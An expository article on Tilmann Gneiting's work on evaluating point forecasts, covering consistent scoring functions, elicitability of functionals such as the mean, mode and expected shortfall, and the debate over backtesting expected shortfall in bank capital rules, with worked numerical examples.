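# Tilmann Gneiting's "Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts" and consistent scoring functions

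## Why a point forecast needs a stated target

A point forecast is a single number that forecasts an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or next quarter's sales. People usually judge such forecasts by computing each one's error once the outcome is known and averaging the errors. The forecaster with the lowest average is considered the best. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting argues that this procedure can rank forecasters badly wrong. It works only if the forecasters knew beforehand either the formula for the error or which feature of their beliefs the number should represent.

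Gneiting, then a professor at the University of Heidelberg, released "Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts" as a preprint in December 2009, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the final version as a review article in June 2011. Gneiting gathered much of the theory from earlier work in decision theory, economics and meteorology, and added some theorems of his own. By August 2025, EconPapers listed 448 citations of the article.

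A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster assigns to the possible outcomes. A functional is a rule that takes a probability distribution and returns a feature of it, such as its mean or median. A scoring function S(x, y) gives the penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y. The optimal point forecast, also called the Bayes rule, is the number x that minimises the expected value of S(x, Y), where the outcome Y follows the forecaster's predictive distribution.

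### One belief, four best answers

Suppose a forecaster thinks an outcome will be 1, 2 or 12, each with probability one third, and must give one number. Under squared error, (x − y)², a forecast of 5 has an expected score of (16 + 9 + 49)/3 = 24.67, and a forecast of 2 has an expected score of (1 + 0 + 100)/3 = 33.67. The mean, 5, has the lowest expected score of any forecast. This holds for any distribution with a finite variance, because the expected squared error equals the variance plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. Here the variance is 24.67, and a forecast of 2 adds 3² = 9.

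Absolute error, |x − y|, reverses the order. The median, 2, has an expected score of (1 + 0 + 10)/3 = 3.67, and 5 has (4 + 3 + 7)/3 = 4.67. Moving the forecast from 2 to 5 brings it 3 units closer to one outcome but 3 units further from the other two. The choice doesn't depend on how far away the largest outcome is. If that outcome were 120 instead of 12, the median would still be 2, while the mean would rise to 41.

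Two further measures are common for quantities that are always positive. Absolute percentage error, |(x − y)/y|, divides the error by the outcome, and relative error, |(x − y)/x|, divides it by the forecast. In this example, a forecast of 1 minimises absolute percentage error and a forecast of 12 minimises relative error.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
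|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.67 | 4.00 | 0.47 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 33.67 | 3.67 | 0.61 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 4.67 | 2.03 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 73.67 | 7.00 | 5.33 | 0.58 |

Each row has the best score in one column, though the forecaster's beliefs are the same throughout. If someone asks her for a "best guess" and chooses the column afterwards, her grade depends mostly on that choice.

The answers differ because the distribution is skewed. When a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, its mean, median and mode coincide, and that common value is optimal under any penalty that depends only on the size of the error and grows with it. Clive Granger published a result of this kind in 1969. For such distributions, squared and absolute error lead to the same forecast. Rainfall and sales are usually skewed, since they cannot fall below zero but can occasionally be very large, so the choice between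 the two penalties usually matters.

### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

Gneiting's own demonstration simulates a highly volatile asset. Its value on day t is Y = Z², where Z is a normal random variable with mean zero and variance σ². Each day's variance is 0.20 times the previous day's Z², plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.05, so a large move one day raises the variance the next. Economists use models of this type because market volatility comes in clusters. Over the long run, the variance and the asset's value both average 1.

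Three forecasters predict the value one day ahead. The statistician knows the process and the current σ², and she reports the true conditional mean, which is σ² itself. The optimist says 5 every day. The pessimist says 0.05 every day. Nobody would dispute that the statistician is the most skilled of them. Over 100,000 forecasts their average scores were:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
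|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Lowest score | Statistician | Pessimist | Pessimist | Optimist |

The statistician has the best score in only one of the four columns. Under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beats her, which is surprising because he forecasts the same number every day. She loses because she forecasts the mean, and the square of a normal variable falls below its mean about 68% of the time. Under absolute percentage error the pessimist wins easily, since a forecast that is too low can never be more than 100% off. The enormous figures in that column come from days when the value was almost zero and the forecasts were many times too high. Relative error instead favors high forecasts like the optimist's, because it divides the error by the forecast.

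Gneiting then adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows and also which scoring function applies. Mr. Bayes reports the optimal point forecast for each scoring function.

| Scoring function | Mr. Bayes's forecast | His score | Best score among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | σ² (the mean) | 5.07 | 5.07 |
| Absolute error | 0.455σ² (the median) | 0.86 | 0.96 |
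| Absolute percentage error | 0.0000000001 | 1.00 | 14,000 |
| Relative error | 2.366σ² | 0.75 | 0.87 |

He ties with the statistician under squared error, where their forecasts are identical, and wins every other comparison. Since the two have the same information, the whole improvement from 0.97 to 0.86 under absolute error comes from reporting the median instead of the mean. The statistician therefore lost to the pessimist because she forecast a different quantity from the one on which the evaluator graded her, not because of what she knew.

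The percentage column is stranger. Mr. Bayes forecasts values close to zero and is wrong by 100% every day, yet he beats the pessimist by a factor of 14,000. He wins because he knows the scoring function, but nobody could use his forecast. That seems a good reason to doubt percentage error as a measure for data of this kind, even when everyone knows the scoring function in advance.

### What evaluators were using

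Gneiting surveyed the 2008 volumes of twelve leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. He found 208 articles that summarised forecasting performance as an average score or a simple transformation of one. Of these, 177 used squared error, 51 used absolute error and 18 used absolute percentage error. Many articles used several measures, particularly in the two forecasting journals.

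Gneiting collected four surveys, published between 1982 and 2007, of the error measures businesses used. In the earliest, 27% of respondents used squared error and 9% used absolute percentage error. In the three later surveys, 6% to 10% used squared error and 44% to 52% used absolute percentage error, presumably because firms forecast demand, sales and costs, which are never negative. *Operational Research* (2023), a broad review of that field, still describes the mean absolute percentage error as very popular in practice.

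Given the optimal forecasts above, these counts mean that researchers mostly rewarded forecasts of the mean, while many firms rewarded forecasts of something lower than the median. Gneiting says few people in either group recognised the problem. One of his examples is the US Census Bureau, which planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures of accuracy, including the root mean squared error and the mean absolute percentage error. Its scientists could not design one set of estimates to minimise both.

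An implied target can also go unnoticed for years. Meteorologists introduced a score called SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space) in 2010, and it is now commonly used to evaluate rainfall forecasts from both physics-based and machine-learning models. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, worked out which forecasts minimise it. The optimal forecast depends on where the forecaster's cumulative distribution crosses that of the local climate. Two places with identical predictive distributions for tomorrow's rain can therefore have different optimal forecasts, with the wetter forecast at the place with the drier climate. A team that tunes its model to do well on SEEPS may end up producing such forecasts without having chosen to.

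### Two remedies

Murphy and Daan saw this difficulty before Gneiting. In a 1985 chapter on forecast evaluation, they assumed that forecasters receive a "directive", such as an instruction to forecast the expected value, and said that the evaluation measure should correspond to it. They called such a measure "consistent", a term Gneiting later defined formally. Mean squared error, for example, corresponds to the directive to forecast the expected value.

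In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) pointed out that economic surveys ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some forecasters may report a mean and others a mode, a median or another quantile. To check, they used the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants give both point predictions and probability distributions for growth and inflation. Most point predictions lay close to the centre of the same person's distribution. Those that didn't tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the mean, median or mode. Leaving "best" undefined may therefore let forecasters lean towards optimism as well as choose between kinds of average.

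Forecasters still do not all mean the same thing by a point forecast. The European Central Bank runs a similar survey, and in 2023 it asked participants how they produce their forecasts. Most said their point forecast refers to the mean of their reported distribution, but the ECB (2024) found that the share naming the median or mode, or saying that the reference varies, had grown over time. Participants also said that they based over 75% of their probability distributions essentially on judgement, compared with about 40% of their point forecasts. Many seem to produce the two separately.

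Gneiting offers two solutions. The evaluator can disclose the scoring function beforehand, so that each forecaster can work out the optimal forecast under it, as Mr. Bayes does. This works even for a measure with an unusual target, such as absolute percentage error. Alternatively, the evaluator can name the functional, such as the mean or the 90% quantile (the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability 90%), and score the answers with a function for which that functional is the optimal point forecast. This spares the forecaster from working out which forecast is optimal under a scoring function, but the evaluator must find a scoring function that fits. Gneiting's Theorem 1 establishes that both approaches rely on the same pairing of functional and scoring function.

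Both remedies allow the use of several measures, which Fildes and Goodwin recommended to organisations in 2007. Gneiting agrees with the recommendation, provided all the measures suit the same target.

Gneiting considers both remedies second best to forecasting a whole predictive distribution. Point forecasts remain in use because decisions, market mechanisms, reporting rules or tradition require them. In the example above, a forecaster who publishes "1, 2 or 12, with equal chance" lets each reader compute 5, 2, 1 or 12, depending on how that reader weighs errors. Gneiting (2012), in slides for a talk with the same title as the article, connected this to a puzzle in economics. Leitch and Tanner had found in 1993 that the usual error measures for interest-rate forecasts bore little relation to trading profits. A student, Sam Dörken, tried to replicate and extend their study with methods grounded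 in decision theory. He found a clear but far from tight relation, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 between squared or absolute error and the profits from four trading rules.

Forecasts of whole distributions also need a suitable score. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and had five invented forecasters issue a distribution for each. The best-informed forecaster used her information correctly. A pessimist had the same information but assumed that the part of each product's life unknown to both of them would be, on average, half its true length. Two proper scoring rules, meaning penalties whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster reports her true beliefs, ranked the best-informed forecaster first, with 0.495 against the pessimist's 0.576 on one and 0.992 against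 1.290 on the other. The linear score, which is minus the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is not proper, and it ranked the pessimist first, with −0.670 against −0.502.

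## Scoring functions that reward the stated target

The second of Gneiting's remedies, naming the functional, needs a scoring function that is "consistent" with it, in Murphy and Daan's term. Let T be the functional, and let t be its value for the forecaster's predictive distribution. A scoring function S is consistent for T if

E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y)

for every other forecast x and for every predictive distribution in some stated class. It is strictly consistent if nothing else does as well as t. The strict version is the useful one, since a function that gives every forecast a penalty of zero is consistent for everything.

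Strict consistency also depends on the class of distributions. If the class includes distributions with infinite variance, squared error is consistent for the mean but not strictly consistent, because under those distributions every forecast, including the mean, has an infinite expected score.

Theorem 1 links Gneiting's two remedies. A scoring function S is consistent for a functional T exactly when T gives an optimal point forecast under S, whatever the predictive distribution. The result follows directly from the definitions, but Gneiting thinks few people appreciate it.

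Theorem 3 connects this to forecasts of whole distributions. If a forecaster publishes a distribution and the evaluator applies squared error to its mean, the result is a proper scoring rule. This is because publishing a false distribution can at most change the mean, and consistency ensures that she cannot expect to gain from that. But the score depends on the forecast only through its mean, so "1, 2 or 12, with equal chance" and "certainly 5" always receive the same score.

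### Deriving every scoring function for the mean

Squared error is one of infinitely many scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. Kent Osband's unpublished 1985 doctoral thesis contains a method for finding them, which Gneiting calls Osband's principle. The method starts with an identification function V(x, y), whose expected value is zero exactly when x is the correct forecast. For the mean, V(x, y) = x − y works, because its expected value is x minus the mean.

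Now take any scoring function S that is consistent for the mean and smooth in the forecast, and write S′(x, y) for its derivative with respect to x. Let the outcome be a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p, and let x be the mean of the two. Since x minimises the expected score, the slope there is zero:

p S′(x, a) + (1 − p) S′(x, b) = 0.

Since x is the mean, we also have

p (x − a) + (1 − p)(x − b) = 0.

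Moving the second term of each equation to the right and dividing one equation by the other gives

S′(x, a)/(x − a) = S′(x, b)/(x − b).

The outcomes a and b could be any numbers on opposite sides of x, so this ratio depends only on the forecast. If we call it h(x), then S′(x, y) = h(x)(x − y), which is h(x)V(x, y).

The last step is to integrate from y, where the forecast is perfect and the penalty is zero, up to x. If φ is a function whose second derivative is h, integration by parts gives

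S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

Penalties cannot be negative, so φ must be convex, meaning it curves upwards. S is the height of the curve φ above its tangent at x, measured at the outcome y. Functions of this form are called Bregman functions. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. For positive quantities, φ(t) = −log t gives y/x − log(y/x) − 1, a penalty called QLIKE that economists often use to evaluate forecasts of market volatility.

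Conversely, every Bregman function is consistent for the mean. If the mean is m, the expected score of x exceeds that of m by φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x). This is the Bregman formula with the mean in place of the outcome, so it is never negative.

Bregman functions can look very different from squared error. With φ(t) = eᵗ, a given forecast x is penalized about twice as much when it is 1 too low as when it is 1 too high. The mean is still optimal because the penalty also contains a factor eˣ, which grows with the forecast and cancels the incentive to aim high. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, notes that economists have generally assumed that an asymmetric penalty must pull the best forecast away from the mean. Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that squared error is the only symmetric Bregman function, up to a constant multiple.

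### Quantiles and expectiles

The same method works for other functionals. Below, 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if the outcome y is at or below the forecast x, and 0 otherwise. The weight w is τ if the outcome is above the forecast, and 1 − τ otherwise.

| Functional | Identification function | Consistent scoring functions | Who characterised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | x − y | φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), φ convex | Savage (1971) |
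| α-quantile | 1(x ≥ y) − α | (1(x ≥ y) − α)(g(x) − g(y)), g nondecreasing | Thomson (1979), Saerens (2000) |
| τ-expectile | 2w(x − y) | w(φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)), φ convex | Gneiting (2011) |

Each row lists all the consistent functions that satisfy some mild conditions: a perfect forecast receives a penalty of zero, and the penalty changes smoothly with the forecast except perhaps where the forecast equals the outcome. Strict consistency requires φ to be strictly convex or g to be strictly increasing.

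The scoring functions for quantiles are called generalised piecewise linear. In the simplest case, g(t) = t, the penalty for a forecast of the 90% quantile is 0.9 for each unit by which it is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the penalty by 0.9 per unit if the outcome lies above it and increases the penalty by 0.1 per unit if the outcome lies below. At the 90% quantile, these outcomes have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, so the expected reduction and increase balance. For the median, both rates are 0.5, and the penalty is half the absolute error.

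Any increasing function g works because quantiles depend only on the order of outcomes. For example, the median of log income is the log of median income. An evaluator can therefore measure absolute errors on a log scale and still reward the median, but squared error on a log scale would no longer reward the mean.

Expectiles, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987, are less familiar. The τ-expectile is the number x at which τ times the average excess of the outcome over x equals (1 − τ) times the average deficit below it. The mean is the case τ = 1/2. For a forecaster who expects 1, 2 or 12 with equal chance, the 0.8-expectile is 8.5, because 0.8 times the single excess of 3.5 equals 0.2 times the sum of the two deficits, 7.5 and 6.5. The 80% quantile of the same distribution is 12.

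Besides the expectile result, Gneiting proved a similar one for ratios of two expectations, which arise when an evaluator weights squared errors by the outcome.

### Features that no scoring function suits

A functional is elicitable if a strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the term in 2008, but Osband's thesis already contained the idea, along with a simple test that shows many functionals are not elicitable.

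If a functional has a strictly consistent scoring function S, and two distributions share the same value t of the functional, then any mixture of them also has the value t. Mathematicians say that such a functional has convex level sets, and Gneiting states the result as Theorem 6. Because S is strictly consistent, t has the lowest expected score under each distribution. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two the outcome comes from. The expected score of any forecast under this mixture is the average of its expected scores under the two distributions, so t still has the lowest expected score and must be the functional's value for the mixture. The same argument holds for unequal weights.

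The variance fails this test. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has variance zero, and so does one that is certain to be 10, but an equal mixture of the two has variance 25. Any scoring function that rewarded a forecast of zero in both certain cases would also reward it for the mixture. So the variance is not elicitable, and neither is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. A forecaster can still provide the variance indirectly by reporting the means of Y and Y², which together determine it.

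The mode is harder to classify. It passes Osband's test, because if two distributions peak in the same place, any mixture of them peaks there too. For outcomes that are categories or counts, the mode can be elicited with a scoring function that assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong forecast and 0 to a right one. This function fails for continuous quantities because every forecast has zero probability of being exactly right. Allowing a margin of error c changes the target to the midpoint of the most probable interval of length 2c. In the March 2010 version of the article, Gneiting wrote that he did not know whether the mode was elicitable.

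*The mode functional is not elicitable* (Heinrich, 2014) proved the claim in its title for the case where the outcome can have any probability density. The proof relied on densities with a tall, narrow peak that contains almost none of the probability. A sample of any size may contain no observations near such a peak. This left open whether the mode was elicitable for the smoother densities that people assume in practice.

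No scoring function is strictly consistent for the mode, even if every density is continuous and has a single peak, as Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) showed in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* If a density is almost flat between 0 and 10, with a very slight peak at 3, a strictly consistent function must give a forecast of 3 a lower expected penalty than a forecast of 7. If the slight peak is at 7 instead, the order must reverse. As the peaks shrink, both densities approach the same flat one, so 3 and 7 must have equal expected penalties under that flat density. Repeating this argument for other points and intervals shows that the penalty must be essentially the same for every forecast, so it cannot reward forecasting the mode.

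The indirect method that works for the variance also fails for the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that one cannot recover the mode from a small set of other features that have identification functions. This matters for some published forecasts. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler note that the Bank of England's Inflation Report gave a mean, a median and a mode.

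Gneiting had also asked when convex level sets are enough to make a functional elicitable. For functionals with a single numerical value and distributions with bounded densities, Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) found in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* that convex level sets are enough under two main conditions. The functional must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the distribution changes its value only slightly. It must also be possible to raise or lower its value by slightly adjusting any distribution. The mode is not continuous, because when a density has two peaks of almost equal height, a tiny change can move the mode from one to the other.

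Steinwart and colleagues base their proof on geometry. For a given value t, the distributions whose functional is below t form one convex set and those above t form another. A flat boundary separates the two sets and gives the identification function. Integrating this function, as in Osband's principle, gives a scoring function. They credit much of the approach to Nicolas Lambert, whose earlier proof of a similar theorem contained an error that they corrected.

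Continuity cannot simply be dropped, as the largest possible outcome shows. If it is 10 under one distribution and 100 under another, it is 100 under any mixture that gives the second distribution a positive weight, even one in a million. A forecast of 100 would therefore need a better expected score than a forecast of 10 at every positive weight, but a worse one at weight zero. This is impossible because expected scores change gradually with the weight. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) contains a general version of this argument. Frongillo and Kash (2015) showed in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* that convex level sets are not sufficient in general for functionals with several components.

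### When consistent functions disagree

Consistency guarantees that the correct forecast has the best expected score. It guarantees much less about how the scores of two incorrect forecasts compare, which is a serious limit because real forecasts are nearly always somewhat wrong.

Suppose the outcome is always 4, forecaster A says 2 and forecaster B says 7. A has the lower squared error (4 against 9), but B has the lower QLIKE score (0.131 against 0.307). Both functions are strictly consistent for the mean, and both would give a forecast of 4 a perfect score.

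The disagreement can arise only when the two forecasts err on opposite sides of the true value. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, explain that under weak conditions a strictly consistent function for a single number gives a better score to a forecast that lies between the true value and a rival forecast than to the rival. Every such function would therefore rank a forecast of 3 above A's 2. Over many days, however, one forecaster's number will rarely lie between the true value and the other's every time.

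Patton worked out when the choice of function is harmless. Three conditions are sufficient for all Bregman functions to agree on which of two forecasters has the lower expected score:

- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more.
- Their models are correctly specified for the mean.
- Neither model contains estimation error.

Under these conditions the better-informed forecaster reports the true mean given everything the two of them know. She could have copied her rival's number, so no consistent scoring function can rank her lower. If any of the conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the function. Economic forecasters will seldom meet all three, because they estimate imperfect models from limited and often private data.

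Patton's data on US inflation show that this happens in practice. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which beat those of the Michigan survey of consumers. The rankings changed under Bregman functions that penalise errors in one direction more heavily. Among individual professional forecasters, only some pairs kept their order across a range of functions.

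Patton concludes that naming the target is generally not enough, so evaluators should use only the first of Gneiting's two remedies and announce the one scoring function they will use. This seems right for anyone who has to build a model. A modeller who could forecast only 2 or 7 would not know which to choose if she were told only to forecast the mean.

The evaluator must still choose among the consistent scoring functions. Fissler and Ziegel say that a decision-maker who knows what forecast errors cost should use those costs, and they regard the choice in other cases as an open problem. Gneiting favours Bregman functions for which a change of units, such as currency, multiplies every score by the same factor. Squared error and QLIKE both have this property, so another criterion is needed to choose between them.

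Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues responded to an earlier version of Patton's analysis in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) by looking at all the consistent functions at once. They proved that every Bregman function is a weighted sum of simple functions, each with a threshold θ. Each simple function gives a penalty of |y − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome y, and zero otherwise.

These penalties have an economic meaning. Suppose a project costs θ and will bring in revenue y, and an investor goes ahead if the forecast of revenue exceeds the cost. In the example above, a project that costs 3 would earn a profit of 1. An investor who trusts B's forecast of 7 goes ahead and earns that profit, but one who trusts A's forecast of 2 stays out. If the project costs 6, the investor who trusts B loses 2, and the one who trusts A stays out again. B's forecast is better for costs between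 2 and 4, and A's is better for costs between 4 and 7.

The scoring functions differ only in how much weight they put on each threshold. Squared error weights them all equally. QLIKE gives each a weight of 1/θ², so a threshold of 3 counts four times as much as one of 6. This is why QLIKE favours B, whose mistakes occur at the higher thresholds.

Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average elementary score against θ, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every consistent scoring function. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the ranking depends on the weights, so a competition would still need to announce a scoring function. A user who knows which thresholds matter to her can compare the forecasters at those thresholds on the plot. The method also works for quantiles and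 expectiles.

### Skill, calibration and chance

Average scores also vary by chance, so researchers commonly use Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test to check whether the difference between two averages is statistically significant. Recent work extends such tests in two directions.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, express an average score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty of the outcome. Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if the forecasts were corrected with a linear regression of outcomes on forecasts. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant one. They applied this to forecasts of the daily variance of US stock-index futures from 2008 to the start of 2022, using the HAR model, which is based on price movements within the day, and the GARCH model, a standard baseline.

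| Model | QLIKE score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
| GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |

HAR scores better than GARCH, but a conventional calibration test rejects HAR and not GARCH. The decomposition explains both results by showing that HAR's forecasts are slightly biased but separate calm days from volatile ones much better than GARCH's. Dimitriadis and Puke provide tests for each component. For US inflation, the professional and consumer surveys are similarly calibrated, but the professionals discriminate significantly better, even though the overall scores typically don't differ significantly.

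When a study makes many forecast comparisons at once, some differences will look significant by luck. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) construct confidence bands that cover all the comparisons jointly, for any elicitable functional and for whole distributions. In one application, they compared a macroeconomic model whose parameters change over time with a fixed-parameter version. The model with changing parameters had the better estimated score at every horizon, by 15% at the first, but the joint bands supported an improvement only up to the third quarter.

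They also compared 2022 temperature forecasts for Europe from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with forecasts based on Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model. The best Pangu-Weather version, which used a statistical method to turn single forecasts into distributions, was significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead. The Centre's physics-based forecasts were more accurate beyond 150 hours.

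## Expected shortfall and the dispute over testing bank risk models

Banks must hold capital against possible losses on their trading portfolios. Regulators base the amount on a single number from the bank's own forecast of its losses, so they need to choose a functional. For many years they used value at risk (VaR), a quantile of the loss distribution. The 99% VaR is the loss that a portfolio exceeds on 1% of days. The main alternative to VaR is expected shortfall (ES), which Gneiting's article calls conditional value-at-risk. The 97.5% ES is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Below, losses are positive, so the worst outcomes lie in the upper tail, although several of the papers use the opposite sign.

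### Why regulators came to prefer ES

Suppose a bank lends 100 to a borrower who has a 4% chance of repaying nothing. The 95% VaR is zero however large the loan, because the bank loses nothing in 96% of cases. The 95% ES is 80, because the bank loses 100 in four fifths of the worst 5% of cases and nothing in the rest.

Suppose the bank makes two such loans to independent borrowers. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100, even though each loan alone has a VaR of zero. The bank could bring its VaR back to zero by lending all 200 to one borrower, which is riskier. ES ranks the two choices correctly, with 103 for the pair of loans and 160 for the single large one.

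A risk measure is called coherent if it meets four conditions that Artzner and colleagues set out in 1999. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, explain what each means for a bank:

- Combining two portfolios never produces more risk than the sum of their separate risks.
- Multiplying a position by some factor multiplies its risk by the same factor.
- Adding a certain loss of some amount raises the risk by that amount.
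- A portfolio whose losses are always at least as large as another's has at least as much risk.

ES meets all four. VaR fails the first, as the two loans show.

### Two portfolios that defeat every scoring function

Expected shortfall (ES) at the 90% level is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Stefan Weber showed in 2006 that ES is not elicitable, and Gneiting proves it in Theorem 11 using two simple distributions.

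| | Possible losses | 90% VaR | 90% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio 1 | 0 (90%), 2 (5%), 10 (5%) | 0 | 6 |
| Portfolio 2 | 4 (90%), 6 (10%) | 4 | 6 |
| Even mixture | 0 (45%), 2 (2.5%), 4 (45%), 6 (5%), 10 (2.5%) | 4 | 6.5 |

The worst 10% of the mixture consists of the 10s, the 6s and enough of the 4s to make up the last 2.5%. Their average is (2.5 × 10 + 5 × 6 + 2.5 × 4)/10 = 6.5. Both portfolios have an ES of 6 but their mixture has an ES of 6.5, so the level sets of ES are not convex and no strictly consistent scoring function for it can exist.

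The ES of the mixture rises because the two portfolios have different VaRs. A loss of 2 is in the worst tenth of portfolio 1's losses, but in the mixture the losses of 4 from portfolio 2 take its place. If two portfolios have the same VaR and the same ES, any mixture of them also has that VaR and ES.

Gneiting wrote in the 2010 preprint that the result "challenges" the use of ES as a predictive measure of risk, and that it was unclear how one might assess and compare ES forecasts. In the published article, he wrote more cautiously that the result "may challenge" the use of ES, and noted that an existing method could test ES forecasts but not rank competing ones. Much of the later dispute was about this distinction between testing and ranking.

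### Can anyone backtest ES?

In October 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, proposed basing capital requirements on the 97.5% ES instead of the 99% VaR. The two are almost equal for a normal distribution. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, the ES is 5.04 and the VaR is 4.54, so the change would raise capital requirements where extreme losses are more likely.

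The Committee kept VaR for backtesting, which means checking past forecasts against the losses that followed. The test counts breaches, which are days when the loss exceeded the forecast. A correct 99% VaR model should have about 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days. A bank with up to four breaches is in the green zone, and a bank with ten or more is in the red zone.

Critics took this split as an admission that nobody could backtest ES, and cited Gneiting's theorem as the reason. *Risk* magazine had already run the headline "Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant" in March 2013. International insurance supervisors later chose VaR for their own capital standard, partly because they saw no backtest for ES.

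Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, replied that the critics had confused two tasks. A scoring function helps a bank choose the best of several models that forecast the same losses. A regulator has to decide whether one bank's model is acceptable, and cannot judge that from an average score of, say, 3.7 without a rival's score for comparison. They pointed out that the VaR backtest does not rely on VaR being elicitable. It works because the number of breaches follows a known distribution whenever the forecasts are right. The variance is not elicitable either, yet people have tested variance forecasts for decades.

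They also proposed three tests of ES. The second adds up the losses on days when the loss exceeded the 97.5% VaR, each divided by that day's forecast of ES. Over 250 days a correct model should have 6.25 such days on average, so the test statistic is

Z = 1 − (sum of loss/ES on breach days)/6.25.

Z averages zero if the forecasts are right and falls below zero if the model understates risk. For example, a bank with ten breaches and losses averaging 1.1 times the forecast ES has Z = 1 − 11/6.25 = −0.76. The threshold for rejecting a model at the 5% level was close to −0.7 for all but the most fat-tailed distributions they tried, so this bank would normally fail. Because the threshold varies so little, the bank needs to store only each day's forecast ES and any breach loss.

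Acerbi and Szekely simulated how often each test would detect a faulty model, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Their third test requires the whole predictive distribution for each day and estimates expected shortfall from where the actual losses fell within those distributions.

| How true losses differ from the model | Second ES test | Third ES test | Basel VaR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% larger throughout | 51.8% | 25.2% | 37.4% |
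| 53% larger throughout | 98.5% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Fatter tails and higher variance | 43.4% | 48.9% | 37.7% |
| Much fatter tails, same variance | 8.6% | 31.4% | 7.4% |

These figures refute the claim that ES is impossible to test, but they are weaker evidence that ES is easier to test than VaR. The second test has only a modest lead in most rows, and some of that lead may come from using 6.25 tail days a year instead of 2.5. It also almost never detects a model with the right variance but the wrong tail, the kind of mistake ES is supposed to expose.

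### A definition that ES fails

Acerbi and Szekely wrote in 2014 that elicitability "has in fact nothing to do with backtesting". They partly conceded their critics' point in *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017), which made elicitability a necessary condition for backtestability.

Under their definition, a functional is backtestable if it has an identification function whose expected value is zero only for the correct forecast and always increases with the forecast. The sign of the expected value then shows whether a model forecasts too high or too low. Integrating the identification function gives a scoring function, as in Osband's principle, so every backtestable functional is also elicitable. ES and the variance are not backtestable because they are not elicitable.

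Their way round this is a "ridge backtest", which also uses the VaR forecast but limits the harm from getting it wrong. Let e be the forecast of ES, v the forecast of VaR, L the loss, and p the level. Write (L − v)⁺ for the amount by which the loss exceeds v, or zero if it doesn't. The daily test value is

B = e − v − (L − v)⁺/(1 − p).

This relies on a result of Rockafellar and Uryasev. The expected value of v + (L − v)⁺/(1 − p) is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest value is the true ES. B therefore averages e minus the true ES when the VaR is right, and less when it is wrong. An error in VaR can make the bank appear to understate ES, but it cannot hide an understatement. The name comes from walking along a mountain ridge, where a step to either side leads downhill.

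Portfolio 1 above shows how the ridge backtest differs from the 2014 test. The portfolio's true ES is 6. Suppose the bank forecasts an ES of 5 and a VaR of 4. Only the loss of 10 counts as a breach, and it has a probability of 5%, so the expected value of Z in the second test is 1 − (0.05 × 10)/(0.1 × 5) = 0, the same as for correct forecasts. The expected value in the ridge backtest is 5 − 4 − (0.05 × 6)/0.1 = −2. Half of this comes from the understated ES and half from the wrong VaR.

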